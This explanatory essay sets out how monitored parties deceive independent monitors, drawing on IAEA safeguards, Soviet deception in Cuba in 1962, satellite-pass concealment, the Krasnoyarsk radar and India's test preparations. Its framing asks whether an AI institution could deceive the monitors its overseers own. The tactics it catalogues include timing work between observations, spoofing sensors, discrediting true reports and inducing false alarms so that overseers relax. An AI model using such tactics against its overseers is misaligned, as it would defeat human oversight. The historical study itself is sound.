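# How monitored parties deceive independent monitors, and whether a more capable AI institution could do the same

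## How monitoring works and how it can be deceived

Monitoring is the gathering of evidence about whether someone keeps a rule. The overseer is the party that wants this evidence and acts on it, such as a treaty body, a regulator or a rival government. The monitored party is the state, company, machine or institution being watched. A monitor is anything that gives the overseer evidence, such as a satellite, a camera, a seal on a container or a team of inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. By the IAEA's count, about 275 inspectors regularly did this work in 2022, so the agency relies on instruments for much of the monitoring.

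*Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) distinguishes denial, which keeps true information from a monitor, from deception, which causes the overseer to believe something false. In practice the two go together, because an overseer rarely keeps believing a false story once the true facts leak out. Maskirovka, the Soviet and Russian military practice, combines concealment with decoys, feints and false information. In most known cases, the monitored party is a state. A newer question is whether an AI institution more capable than its overseers could deceive the monitors they own. An AI institution is a body, such as a verification agency, whose work is done mainly by AI systems under limits that humans set.

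### From object to decision

Suppose a state secretly builds a reactor to make plutonium. The reactor has signatures, observable traces by which an outsider could recognise it, such as its shape, heat, radio emission or the isotope ratios in its waste. Its cooling water, for example, leaves the site warmer than the river it enters. An infrared sensor on a satellite records the difference, a radio link carries the reading to the ground, an analyst decides what the warm patch means, and an overseer decides what to do about it. That whole route is one channel, and an inspector with a sampling kit would be another. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) lists this use of satellites as a possibility, with ground and water temperatures accurate to one degree.

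The monitored party can interfere at any point along the route. At the object, denial might mean cooling the reactor's water in a long tunnel before releasing it. Deception might mean putting the reactor beside a steelworks whose furnaces would seem to explain the heat, or building a decoy (a false object with the signatures of a real one) in another valley.

At the sensor, denial can be as simple as releasing warm water only between satellite passes. Deception at the sensor is called spoofing, which means feeding it a false signal that it reports as real. For example, if the overseer has left a thermometer in the river, the monitored party can spoof it with a bucket of cold water. The line between a decoy and spoofing is not sharp, but it matters for defence. A tamper-proof casing may protect a sensor against spoofing, but it gives no protection against a good decoy, because the sensor is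 then working as it should.

A monitored party can jam or cut the link that transmits the data, or it can substitute other data. A genuine reading from the day before is a good substitute because only its date is wrong. The IAEA therefore trusts data from unattended equipment only if they come from the intended source, nobody has changed them in transit, and they belong to a known time.

Interpretation is easier to manipulate. Denial here means withholding context from the analyst, and deception means supplying an innocent explanation. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, drew on experimental psychology to argue that reinforcing what a target already believes is far easier than changing its mind. In his most extreme example, British intelligence tried during the Second World War to discredit a German agent it had secretly turned, hoping to make its other turned agents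 look more credible. The Germans went on trusting him no matter how blatant his behaviour was.

The last stage is the overseer, who decides whether to act on the findings. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) places "gatekeepers" between analysts and decision-makers to choose which findings are passed on. At this stage, denial means keeping a report from reaching the overseer, and deception means giving the overseer a convincing case for inaction.

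A deceiver's false signals can also be lost or distorted on the way to the target. Daniel and colleagues list five possible outcomes for a planted clue: it arrives as intended, it arrives garbled, the target misreads it, the target dismisses it, or it never arrives. They still concluded from their historical cases that deception rarely fails, partly because targets search eagerly for clues and deceivers are eager to provide them. They also described a survey of ten intelligence windfalls, five genuine and five planted. The recipients accepted all five plants and discounted four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true. Ten cases prove little, but they suggest that suspicion alone is a poor way to tell planted information from genuine information.

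Deceivers benefit from learning whether the target believes their story, and Godson and Wirtz count such feedback among the components of a successful deception campaign. Wartime deceivers had to spy to get it, but a state under inspection is entitled to some of it, because the standard safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to report its inspection results to the state, usually within 60 days, including any discrepancies it found.

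Daniel and colleagues distinguish deception that misleads, making the target certain of one wrong answer, from deception that only increases ambiguity. Misleading the target gains the deceiver more in war, but ambiguity may be enough under a treaty, because an overseer usually needs fairly clear evidence before it can act.

### What the main monitors record and miss

Overhead monitoring, meaning observation from aircraft or satellites, comes in four main kinds.

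| Kind | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic | Shape, size, shadows, vehicle tracks, changes between two dates | Anything under a roof or cloud, or in darkness |
| Infrared | Heat from engines, reactors and working buildings | Cold or well-insulated objects; the cause of the heat |
| Radar | Outlines and metal surfaces, at night and through cloud | Colour, markings, most interiors; a cheap metal reflector can return as strong an echo as a vehicle |
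| Signals collection | Radio traffic, radar emissions, test data that missiles transmit in flight | Parties that keep silent or use buried cables; often the content of encrypted messages |

All four work from outside, and the monitored party can often calculate a satellite's orbit. More frequent passes shorten the unobserved periods between them. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists radar imagery and satellites with a high revisit rate among the services the agency now uses.

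Inspectors inside a building can count items, weigh them, measure their radiation, read the records and wipe surfaces for minute traces of nuclear material. They can miss anything that is off their route or was removed before they came, and the rules leave room for both. For a routine inspection under the standard agreement, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice where plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% is present, and a week elsewhere, though it may make some visits unannounced. Routine access covers only agreed "strategic points" and the records. A state may also ask for managed access, which lets it shield commercial or weapons-relevant secrets during some visits, provided inspectors can still do their job. Each of these limits has a legitimate reason, but also helps a state that wants to stage an inspection by preparing the site, staff or records to give a false picture. One known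 trick is to lend material from one plant to another so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA counters this by inspecting both plants at almost the same time.

Inspectors leave instruments in place to monitor a site between visits. The simplest is the metal seal. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, the inside of each seal carries unique markings, which staff record beforehand and compare when the seal comes back. A seal can show that someone opened a container, but it can't prevent them from doing so. A thief can also leave the seal intact by cutting through the container's back wall and welding it shut. One electronic seal that the IAEA describes sends a pulse of light round a fibre loop about eight times a second, logs every opening, and erases its cryptographic keys if someone breaks into the housing.

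Cameras take still pictures at intervals, which must be shorter than the fastest possible removal so that at least two frames catch any movement and show its direction. The IAEA adds radiation detectors because cameras can show movement but not radiation. According to an older IAEA article, a film of a shipping cask leaving a pond also does not show how many fuel elements are inside. A cheat can also tamper with the view in front of the lens without touching the camera. When the 2011 guide came out, the agency was developing a laser range finder to counter this.

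Radiation detectors and scales measure the material itself, but never exactly. In 2011, on-the-spot methods were accurate to a few per cent and laboratory analysis typically to better than one per cent. An operator could try to stay within that margin by removing a little material at a time.

Every device has a known weakness, so the IAEA often covers a hard-to-reach store with two devices that work differently, such as a seal and a camera. It does this to avoid a common failure, in which one cause defeats several channels at once. R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence chief in the Second World War, argued more generally that deception gets harder as the number of channels grows.

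### Four senses of owning a monitor

To say that an overseer "owns" a monitor can mean at least four things, and they come apart more often than one would expect.

The most obvious form of independence is owning the monitoring device, but overseers don't always own theirs. The 2011 guide describes a network of 142 neutron detectors in a plutonium powder plant. The operator owns the network, and the IAEA uses it jointly, with authentication measures to validate the results. The IAEA reported that in 2024–25 state and regional authorities supplied some of the surveillance cameras for joint use. An overseer can use someone else's equipment and still be independent if it can seal and authenticate the parts that matter.

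The monitored party nearly always controls the place where the monitoring device stands, which is different from controlling the device itself. For example, the operator of a nuclear facility controls the lighting, power and contents of the hall where an IAEA camera hangs. If the lights go out, the camera's record becomes inconclusive, so the agency developed battery-powered lamps.

Encryption and digital signatures let an overseer send monitoring data over cables and networks it does not own, but a monitored party can still learn from information that leaks, or cut the line. The IAEA treats even a low-battery warning as sensitive, because anyone who read it would know when cutting mains power would disable the instrument.

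The fourth sense is control of the interpretation, and a German case from the 1920s shows how effective it can be. After the First World War the Allies sent an Inter-Allied Control Commission to check that Germany was disarming. The inspectors were the Allies' own people and, as Godson and Wirtz recount, they became aware of violations but lacked convincing proof of a systematic effort. The Germans gave a mundane explanation for each awkward find, and the Allies, who had their own reasons for preferring these explanations, accepted them. When the commission finished, a British naval inspector, Commander Fanshawe, told his German counterpart "Not one word you uttered was true", and then thanked him for having lied so cleverly that the inspectors were in a position to believe him.

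Software now does part of the interpreting. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that it had authorised deep-learning analysis of surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, which substantially cuts the time inspectors spend on review. Whoever trains and maintains such software gains some control over how the images are interpreted, even if the overseer owns every camera. The IAEA runs the software itself, with outside support. If an overseer left that work to the monitored party, its cameras would no longer provide independent evidence.

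### Missed cheating and false alarms

Every monitor makes mistakes, either by missing cheating or by raising false alarms. Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 checks, 20 of them on parties that are cheating. It raises an alarm in 90% of the cheating cases and 5% of the honest ones. It therefore catches 18 cheats and misses 2, but it also raises 49 false alarms (5% of 980). Just over a quarter of its 67 alarms are real.

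The overseer may well tire of the false alarms and demand stronger evidence before flagging a case. If the stricter setting cuts false alarms to 1% of honest cases but catches only 60% of cheats, false alarms drop to about 10 and missed cheats rise from 2 to 8. Moving the threshold on the same instrument only trades one error for the other, but a better instrument can reduce both.

A deceiver can manipulate either figure. Denial lowers the chance of an alarm when cheating happens. A subtler approach is to cause more alarms when nothing is wrong, through apparent accidents such as power cuts, forklift mishaps and broken seals, until the overseer relaxes the threshold without being asked. The 90% may also be unreliable, because it would normally come from trials, whereas a real cheat chooses the hour, route and quantity to exploit the monitor's weak points. The IAEA keeps some instrument readings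 from operators because an operator who knew both the measured value and the instrument's accuracy could shape each declaration to fall within the margin of error.

Rates like these are hard to obtain for real deceptions. Deceptions that were never exposed cannot be studied, and Heuer notes a bias in the other direction, since historians are drawn to successful deceptions but not to operations without any deception. The known cases therefore cannot show how often monitors fail. They are better evidence of what the monitored party controlled in each case and what exposed the deception.

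## Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, about 145 kilometres from the American coast, and its diplomats soon assured Washington that it would not send any. The United States had no inspectors on the island and no treaty to enforce. It relied on spy planes, intercepted communications and the reports of agents and refugees, and it found the missiles about a month after the first of them reached their launch areas. Both governments later released secret reviews, so readers can compare what the Soviets did with what the Americans received for each of these sources.

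### The doctrine of maskirovka

*A Little Masquerade* (Maier, 2016) lists the three traditional aims of maskirovka as surprising the enemy, influencing what the enemy does, and preserving one's own forces. Current American doctrine directs deception only at enemy forces, but Maier finds that the Russian concept also lets commanders deceive their own troops and civilians.

*Maskirovka* (Beaumont, 1982) describes three levels of Soviet deception, from the everyday camouflage of a single unit to large strategic schemes. The Soviet writers it cites held that the larger deceptions work only if the troops keep up their camouflage. They also wanted the false picture to match what the enemy already had reason to expect. In one wartime success, the Soviets used a captured German lieutenant-colonel to convince the German High Command that 2,500 of its men were fighting their way home through the Soviet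 rear. From August 1944 to April 1945, the Germans dropped supplies, agents and radio operators to this imaginary force. Their attempts to confirm that it existed always left them just short of certain.

### A plan written by hand

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided to deploy missiles in Cuba in the spring of 1962, after the United States had placed medium-range missiles in Turkey and Italy. The first missiles sent, the SS-4s, had a range of about 2,000 kilometres. Khrushchev planned to announce the agreement with Cuba when he visited in November, so the deployment had to stay secret for only a few months.

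Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reconstructs the plan to deploy the missiles largely from the memoirs of General Anatoli Gribkov, who helped run it. At first only five officers worked on the plan, and instead of using a typist they had a colonel with good handwriting write out the proposal. Khrushchev approved the full plan, still handwritten, on 7 July. From May to October officials carried every message about the deployment by hand and sent nothing by radio or cable, even in code. This denial of information worked. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review written a month after the discovery of the missiles, found only one trace of the planning stage, an intercepted personal message sent in April to a Russian in Cuba who had once been at a Soviet missile test range.

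The operation was code-named Anadyr, after a river in the far north-east of Russia. Ordinary soldiers were told only that they were going somewhere cold, and many units received skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. Missile engineers were told that they were taking intercontinental missiles to an Arctic test site. When a general in Cuba asked why he had been sent winter clothing, Gribkov told him to "think like an adult" and explained that tropical kit would have revealed where the troops were going.

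So much secrecy also kept bad news from moving up the chain of command. In late May Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, flew to Havana as "Engineer Petrov" with a delegation of agricultural experts. According to Radchenko and Zubok, in *Blundering on the brink*, he told Khrushchev on his return that Cuba's palm trees would hide the missiles. In July Igor Statsenko, the general whose division would operate them, saw from a helicopter that the palms would hide very little. He and his colleagues told their superiors, but the warning apparently never reached Khrushchev.

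### What the ships gave away

Trains carried the men and equipment by night to eight ports, four in the north and four on the Black Sea, which made the size of the movement harder to see. Guards let nobody leave the loading areas or send a letter. Ship captains sailed without knowing their destination. At a set point in the Atlantic, they opened the envelope that named it while a KGB officer watched.

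The crews stowed missiles in the holds and parked tractors, harvesters and lorries on the top deck. They boarded up recognisable equipment with planks to make it look like part of the ship, and put metal sheets round crated weapons to hide them from infrared cameras. Soldiers spent most of the 18 to 20 days at sea under tarpaulin-covered hatches, in temperatures that reached 120 degrees Fahrenheit (49 Celsius), and came up for air in small groups at night. Local pilots normally boarded ships in the Turkish straits, but the crews lowered them parcels of vodka and caviar instead of letting them aboard.

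The false shipping papers were less successful. Captains declared far less cargo than they carried, falsely claimed to have loaded at Odessa, and often gave their destination as Conakry in Guinea rather than Cuba. American signals collectors noticed because they knew roughly what each ship could hold and could see where it went. By late August they had counted 57 voyages to Cuba in little more than a month. *Soviet Deception and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Clark, 2021) adds that the collectors had been suspicious since 1961, when they began to intercept messages about Cuba-bound ships with blank cargo manifests.

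On 4 August the CIA told President Kennedy that it strongly suspected eleven approaching ships of carrying arms. By the end of the month it had also noticed that chartered Western ships were bringing most of Cuba's food and industrial goods, and correctly guessed that the Soviet ships were being used for military cargo. The Pentagon's intelligence agency, the DIA, still attributed the traffic to trade on 29 August. The tractors on deck may have contributed to the DIA's mistake, but they did not mislead the CIA.

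The Soviets had a more plausible cover story to fall back on, which was that they were arming Cuba for its own defence. On 29 August a U-2, the American high-altitude spy plane, photographed sites for SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles in western Cuba. These were real weapons, and the Soviet Union had already sent the same type to other friendly states. Most American officials concluded that Moscow was helping Cuba to defend itself, and Soviet diplomats encouraged this belief. On 4 September the ambassador assured Robert Kennedy, the President's brother and attorney general, that no surface-to-surface missiles would go to Cuba. A week later the Soviet state news agency announced that the Soviet Union had no need to put offensive nuclear weapons there. The Soviet foreign minister gave President Kennedy similar assurances on 18 October, after the President had seen photographs of the surface-to-surface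 missiles in Cuba.

The Soviet claim that the arms were defensive succeeded where the farm machinery story had failed, partly because much of it was true. It also fitted American analysts' existing belief that Moscow would not risk placing nuclear missiles so far from home. An American intelligence estimate of 19 September repeated that view, though missiles had already reached Cuba.

The Soviets hid men more easily than arms shipments. By late October about 41,900 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, four times the number that American agencies had estimated. In early August the CIA had given Kennedy the combined capacity of five passenger ships, about 3,000 people, as a guide to how many had arrived. A count based on passenger ships left out the soldiers hidden below the hatches of freighters.

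The concealment still left some clues. An SS-4 travelled in one piece, in a package about 68 feet long, and only seven of the Soviet cargo ships on the Cuba run had hatches large enough to take one. When one of these ships, the *Poltava*, sailed in September, some American experts wondered whether it was carrying ballistic missiles. Later that month, analysts recognised the crates on another ship's deck as the type used for the fuselages of Il-28 bombers.

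After the crisis, CIA analysts re-examined the shipping records. In a November 1962 memorandum, reprinted in the CIA's *The Aftermath*, they used hatch sizes and times in port to conclude that six voyages had almost certainly carried missiles, at least 36 in all. *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (Statsenko, 1962) also lists six voyages, and the missiles on them add up to the Soviet figure of 42. The shipping records therefore contained good evidence, but it was much easier to interpret once the analysts knew what they were looking for.

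### True reports from people the CIA distrusted

The first missiles landed on 9 September, according to Statsenko (Hansen puts it a day earlier, at a different port). At Mariel, one of the two ports that received them, the Soviets built a cinder-block wall round the unloading area, and people living within a mile of the waterfront had to leave their homes. Missiles moved only at night, mostly between midnight and five in the morning. Their escorts wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders in memorised Spanish. About an hour before the missiles set off, columns of Cuban lorries left along other routes as decoys. Cuban units also staged road accidents and evacuated people posing as injured. Apart from brief equipment tests, the Soviet troops kept off the radio.

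None of this could stop people from noticing. The missile carriers were too big for the back roads and left a trail of flattened telephone poles and mailboxes. At least one peasant's shack had to be removed so that they could get around a tight corner. Hundreds of Russians in fatigues appeared in Havana, and others went sightseeing there in checked shirts and cheap trousers. Cubans talked about what they saw, and American signals collectors intercepted some of those conversations.

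Since the witnesses would talk anyway, the Soviets and Cubans tried to make them less believable. They passed accurate details of the deployment to anti-Castro émigré groups in the United States, especially in Miami, knowing that the CIA had a low opinion of those groups. Cuban intelligence had also intercepted some 17,000 letters, written between June and September, that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles. In late September it let them through to their addressees in Miami. The Soviets and Cubans intended true reports from discredited sources to make later true reports look unreliable too.

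Hansen judges that this worked and that the CIA ignored the letters, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one former Cuban intelligence officer, and Hansen warns in a footnote that none of the officer's colleagues had published an account to compare with it. The CIA also had plenty of other reasons to doubt such reports. Refugees had been describing missiles in Cuban caves long before there were any, and U-2 flights had repeatedly shown them to be wrong. Some reports in 1962 also described Mongolians and Chinese troops. Clark says there were about 3,500 reports about missiles from human sources before the crisis. The CIA's director, John McCone, later estimated that six were accurate, so an analyst who rejected every report would have been right more than 99% of the time. It is therefore hard to tell how much the planted reports added to the CIA's doubts.

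The CIA did make some use of its human sources. Lehman found that by mid-August, agents and refugees had given analysts enough information to locate construction work and identify some of the anti-aircraft equipment. The most important report, described in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005), came from a low-ranking Cuban agent. The agent's message, dated 7 September, gave coordinates for very secret work near San Cristóbal, west of Havana, that apparently involved missiles. Two refugees had separately reported large missiles heading west from Havana. These reports led intelligence officers to put San Cristóbal at the top of the U-2's list of targets.

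More than a month passed before a plane went to look. By late August the CIA had stopped printing raw reports on the build-up in its wider publications unless photo interpreters had corroborated them. The rule was reasonable after so many false alarms, but it made human reports depend on photographs. When the flights over western Cuba stopped in September, the agency could no longer confirm what agents and refugees said, so its own rule made both sources fail together.

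### Why the sites were visible from the air

On 14 October Major Richard Heyser flew a U-2 over western Cuba and took 928 photographs in six minutes. The next afternoon interpreters found medium-range missiles in the photographs. Clark points out that the Soviets had laid out the launch site near San Cristóbal in their usual way, so the analysts knew the pattern.

Statsenko explained why his men could not have hidden the missile sites. He measured the palm groves and found about 50 trees to the hectare, 12 to 15 metres apart, with crowns three or four metres across, so even the largest crowns would shade only about one-sixteenth of the ground. Each battalion's launch area covered six to ten square kilometres and contained concrete strips, crushed-stone paths and fuelling vehicles. The cables between the vehicles were too short to let them disperse. The division's camouflage nets were made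 for the vegetation of cooler latitudes and stood out against tropical leaves. Heavy rain made dugouts impossible, so the men slept in tents, which he saw no way to hide from aircraft.

Better ground existed. Statsenko's survey parties examined 151 areas to choose ten, and the best they found were flat hollows surrounded by hills 40 to 50 metres high. The Soviet authorities rejected one group of areas because it did not match the General Staff's directive, and another because it lay beneath an international air route. The missile units also arrived after most of the other forces and had to build round the clock to meet their deadlines, which left little time for camouflage.

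Accounts differ on how hard the troops tried to hide the missiles before the Americans found them. According to Hansen, they first tried to hide them from the air after Kennedy's speech of 22 October, when they spread nets and tarpaulins and daubed them with paint or mud. Heitchue (2022) also finds no earlier attempt to conceal the sites from overhead and attributes this to standard procedure. Statsenko insisted that his men had followed every concealment measure when they moved and raised missiles at night. His superior, Biryuzov (1962), told the defence minister in *Some Conclusions and Suggestions concerning the Operations of the Missile Troops* that careless concealment was the troops' main shortcoming and one reason for the exposure. Neither man was a neutral witness, since Statsenko had commanded the division and Biryuzov had vouched for the palm trees as cover. Statsenko's measurements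 are hard to dispute, though, and they suggest that more careful troops would have made the sites harder to interpret but would not have hidden them.

The Soviets might have kept American reconnaissance planes away by force. Their anti-aircraft units in Cuba were ready by 1 October, but Statsenko complained that "for some reason" they had no permission to turn on their surveillance radars until 26 October. A day later they shot down a U-2. He thought the Soviets should have closed Cuban airspace to American reconnaissance before they moved the missiles in. That would also have been denial, but Washington would have learned from it that there was something worth hiding.

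### The gap in American flights

Recognisable missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area on 17 or 18 September, and the Americans could have photographed it from then on. Lehman judged that there was probably no ballistic missile equipment in Cuba during the earlier U-2 flights of 29 August and 5 September.

Until then, U-2s had flown the length of the island about twice a month. On 10 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, pressed the CIA to give up such flights. They worried about the new anti-aircraft missiles, and a U-2 had just been lost over China. Rusk feared an international uproar if another went down. Since the failed CIA-run landing at the Bay of Pigs the year before, Bundy had also suspected that some officers wanted an incident that would force Kennedy to invade Cuba. The CIA's acting director agreed to replace the next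 long flight with four short ones. Two would stay over international waters, two would cross small parts of central and eastern Cuba, and none would cover the west.

The weather caused further delays. The CIA normally cancelled a flight if forecasters expected clouds to cover more than a quarter of the sky, and this was hurricane season, so the four flights were not finished until 7 October. McCone had suspected missiles since August, but he was on his honeymoon in France and learned the extent of the restrictions only when he returned in late September. He objected strongly on 4 October, after seeing on a map how much of Cuba had not been photographed. Five days later Kennedy approved a single quick pass over the west. By the time Heyser flew it, nobody had photographed the San Cristóbal area for 45 days.

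Hansen, who served in both the CIA and the DIA, attributes the delay in discovering the missiles to Soviet deception. He thinks well-staffed analysts trained to recognise deception would probably have uncovered them long before Heyser's flight. Holland puts more weight on the reconnaissance flights that were not made. In his view, discovering the missiles depended on collecting the evidence, however likely analysts thought it was that missiles were there.

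Holland has the stronger case, although the two explanations overlap. If officials had not believed that the build-up was defensive, they would probably have accepted more risk to check it. The Soviets planned to use anti-aircraft missiles to protect the nuclear missiles from air attack, but these also deterred U-2 flights over western Cuba for weeks without being fired. As late as 9 October a CIA officer put the chance of losing a plane over Cuba at one in six. But Soviet cover stories had little to do with Rusk's fear of a diplomatic crisis or Bundy's distrust of the CIA. Better-trained analysts might have argued harder for a flight, but they would still have needed the photographs from it.

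On this evidence, the Soviets clearly deceived American officials through diplomacy and the display of real defensive weapons. They hid the missiles and most of the soldiers at sea, but could not hide that a military build-up was under way. Their silence kept signals collectors from learning the plan but did not give them a false one. Human sources reported the truth, but it was buried among false reports, most of which the Soviets had not created. Overhead photography was the only channel the Soviets had no good way to counter, but for five weeks the Americans did not photograph the right part of Cuba.

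The interpreters found the missiles only five days before 20 October, when Statsenko recorded his first regiment as fully combat-ready. He recorded the whole division as ready a week after that. Some historians doubt that finding the missiles a week or two sooner would have changed much. Holland replies that finding them a week or ten days later could have changed a lot, because Kennedy would have learned at the same moment that the missiles were there and that they were ready to fire.

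A presidential advisory board under James Killian issued the official American review on 4 February 1963. It called the deployment a "near-total intelligence surprise" and, in Hansen's summary, blamed the intelligence agencies for giving too little early warning, failing to put the accumulating signs together for senior officials, and never revising the mistaken estimate of 19 September. Yet Kennedy had imposed some of the limits on what the agencies could report. On 1 September he ordered the CIA to keep the news of the anti-aircraft missiles "nailed right back into the box" until he chose to release it. When Lehman submitted the CIA's own review, he told a superior that he had tried to "write around the President's role" in the passage on such restrictions. The ten-page Killian report does not mention deception. By Hansen's account, American intelligence agencies did not begin to study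 foreign deception systematically until about twenty years later.

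## Hiding from satellites, from Soviet doctrine to India's 1998 tests

Planners could choose when a U-2 arrived over Cuba, but a satellite's arrival times depend on its orbit. Because a satellite coasts under gravity, anyone who can measure its position and speed a few times can predict its path for days ahead. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, while the Earth turns by about 22 degrees, so each pass crosses the equator some 2,500 kilometres west of the one before. Any one place therefore comes into view only a few times a day, for about ten minutes at most, and an ordinary camera is useful only on daylight passes. The operators can shift the orbit by firing thrusters, but fuel is limited, and trackers on the ground soon measure the new path.

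A party that can forecast when a satellite will pass overhead can do its secret work between passes, and it has to look ordinary for only a few minutes at a time.

### Sozinov's instructions for a satellite pass

*Problems of Camouflaging the Air Defense Forces of the Country* (Sozinov, 1974) describes how Soviet air defences could use such a timetable. Lieutenant-General V. Sozinov wrote the article in 1966 for the secret edition of a Soviet military journal, drawing on the experience of the air defence district around Moscow. The CIA obtained it and circulated a translation in 1974. Sozinov wrote that American photographic satellites had a resolution of one to two metres. He also worried about satellites that picked up radar signals, because the signals could reveal a radar's purpose and location.

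Air defence forces were unusually hard to hide from either kind. Their airfields, launch positions and radars stayed in the same places for years, and the troops had to transmit every day to guard Soviet airspace. Sozinov therefore wanted each level of command to know about a pass in time to prepare. Main command posts would receive the forecast up to three days ahead, the larger units below them two days ahead, and smaller units at least one day ahead. The forecast would give the date, time and altitude of the pass and the coordinates of the points beneath it. Duty officers would plot the pass on maps and globes.

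When a photographic satellite came over, troops were to cover their equipment and keep people and vehicles still, while other troops moved about at dummy positions as if the sites were in use. When a signals satellite came over, crews were to switch off any radar or short-range radio not directly engaged in a combat task and postpone maintenance that involved transmitting. New models of this equipment were not to transmit at all. Meanwhile, crews at the dummy positions were to switch on obsolete radars. The satellite would then record what seemed to be a working air defence network, but with older equipment and some of it in the wrong places.

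Roads were harder to hide. Sozinov called them the main features that gave away large air defence sites, and he admitted that attempts to hide long stretches had mostly failed. He recommended joining new roads to the existing network, with as few forks, crossroads and dead ends as possible. He also wanted camouflage specialists to help choose each site and builders to receive the camouflage plans before starting work. The missile troops in Cuba four years earlier had looked for cover only after their superiors had settled most of the plan.

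In much of the article, he complains about the practical problems of camouflage. Factories painted equipment a single shade of green, and repainting it in the field for summer and winter was expensive. Smoke could hide a position but might also stop its crew from fighting. Inflatable dummies were expensive, and people on the ground might notice them in peacetime, so he preferred to save them until war threatened. New camouflage equipment often became obsolete soon after the troops received it. His most serious complaint was that restrictions on transmitting made new equipment harder to operate and so reduced readiness. An air defence unit that stops transmitting whenever a satellite passes is also less able to defend against an attack during those minutes.

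The article is good evidence of what a senior Soviet officer wanted and what he thought the troops lacked, but weak evidence that the routine fooled anyone. The routine also had a flaw that Sozinov did not discuss. If the Americans could listen to the radars by other means between passes, they might notice that the radars fell silent on a satellite's schedule.

### A ban on concealment and a radar too big to conceal

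*Soviet Camouflage, Concealment and Deception* (1983), a secret directive that President Reagan signed that October as NSDD 108, reported that the Soviet Union had set up a directorate for strategic maskirovka and a programme against Western imagery and signals collection. It said that Soviet concealment had enjoyed "previously unsuspected success", which analysts had often discovered only by reviewing many years of intelligence. Reagan ordered a central unit of at least ten people to coordinate work on foreign deception, plus a full-time team on Soviet deception at each agency that collected intelligence. The published text, which is most of the directive according to the Federation of American Scientists, does not describe any of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot judge how large the Soviet success was.

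By then the two countries had partly outlawed concealment. Krepon, an American arms-control scholar, traces the first legal protection for monitoring satellites to two agreements of 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement limited the missiles themselves. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, a phrase that covers satellites and other sensors a state operates from outside the monitored country. Each also promised not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Under the interim agreement, whose text the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, neither side had to change its current practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons, so a factory that had always assembled missiles under a roof could continue to do so. The ban also allowed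 ordinary military camouflage unless it impeded verification of these agreements.

A radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk shows what a state could still do when it could not hide an object. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of a missile attack only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because an inland radar could more easily help direct interceptors against incoming warheads, and the treaty strictly limited such interceptors. Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) records that the Soviet government approved the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1979 as part of its early-warning network. Radars of this type had a receiving antenna 80 metres square and a separate transmitter up to 1.5 kilometres away. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) put the station's height at 30 storeys.

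The radar was meant to watch the country's north-eastern approaches, and a site that complied with the treaty would have been in the far north. The weather there was brutal and there was nothing to support construction, according to *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Krepon's post on the Arms Control Wonk blog, which draws on the memoirs of two former Soviet arms-control experts. Defence minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site. Soviet officials told the Americans that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The claim had some basis, since Podvig notes that the early-warning radars also had a space-tracking role.

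The story failed anyway, because anyone with a photograph could see where the radar stood and which way it faced. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including McGeorge Bundy, publicly rejected it. Soviet officials also knew it was weak. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev conceded that the antenna's direction contradicted the treaty and added that the Americans were disputing the Soviet explanations. Moscow kept to its story until September 1989, when foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart, James Baker, that the station was an early-warning radar, built there for convenience and to save money. In October, Shevardnadze publicly called it "a clear violation", and demolition began in 1990.

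American hardliners had also been partly wrong, because they took the radar as a sign that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war. Podvig's history supports Shevardnadze's more mundane explanation. Satellite photographs were enough to establish the breach but not the motive.

### What the 1995 protest taught India

India had made no promise to leave its nuclear test site uncovered. It had tested one nuclear device in 1974, at Pokhran in the Thar Desert, and had joined neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. In late 1995 American satellites recorded new activity at Pokhran. Declassified emails and cables edited by Burr (2013) show how unsure the analysts were, and one email described the picture as "clear as mud". The analysts puzzled over cables at the site that seemed to change shape from one day to the next, perhaps only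 because the satellite had photographed them from another angle. They also saw many trucks and people at one drilling site, along with what was probably a satellite television truck.

The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary in December and warned against testing. The story reached *The New York Times* within days. No test followed, though Burr's documents cast doubt on whether the protest was decisive. Prime Minister Narasimha Rao had authorised the preparations, but he was ambivalent about nuclear weapons and probably never meant to test. A State Department summary from January 1996 said it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare but not test.

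Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, argues that the photograph used in the protest, which showed vehicles and test equipment on the move, gave India an excellent idea of which signatures American analysts looked for. A state that wants to stop a test by protesting usually has to show some evidence, and the other side can learn from it what to hide next time.

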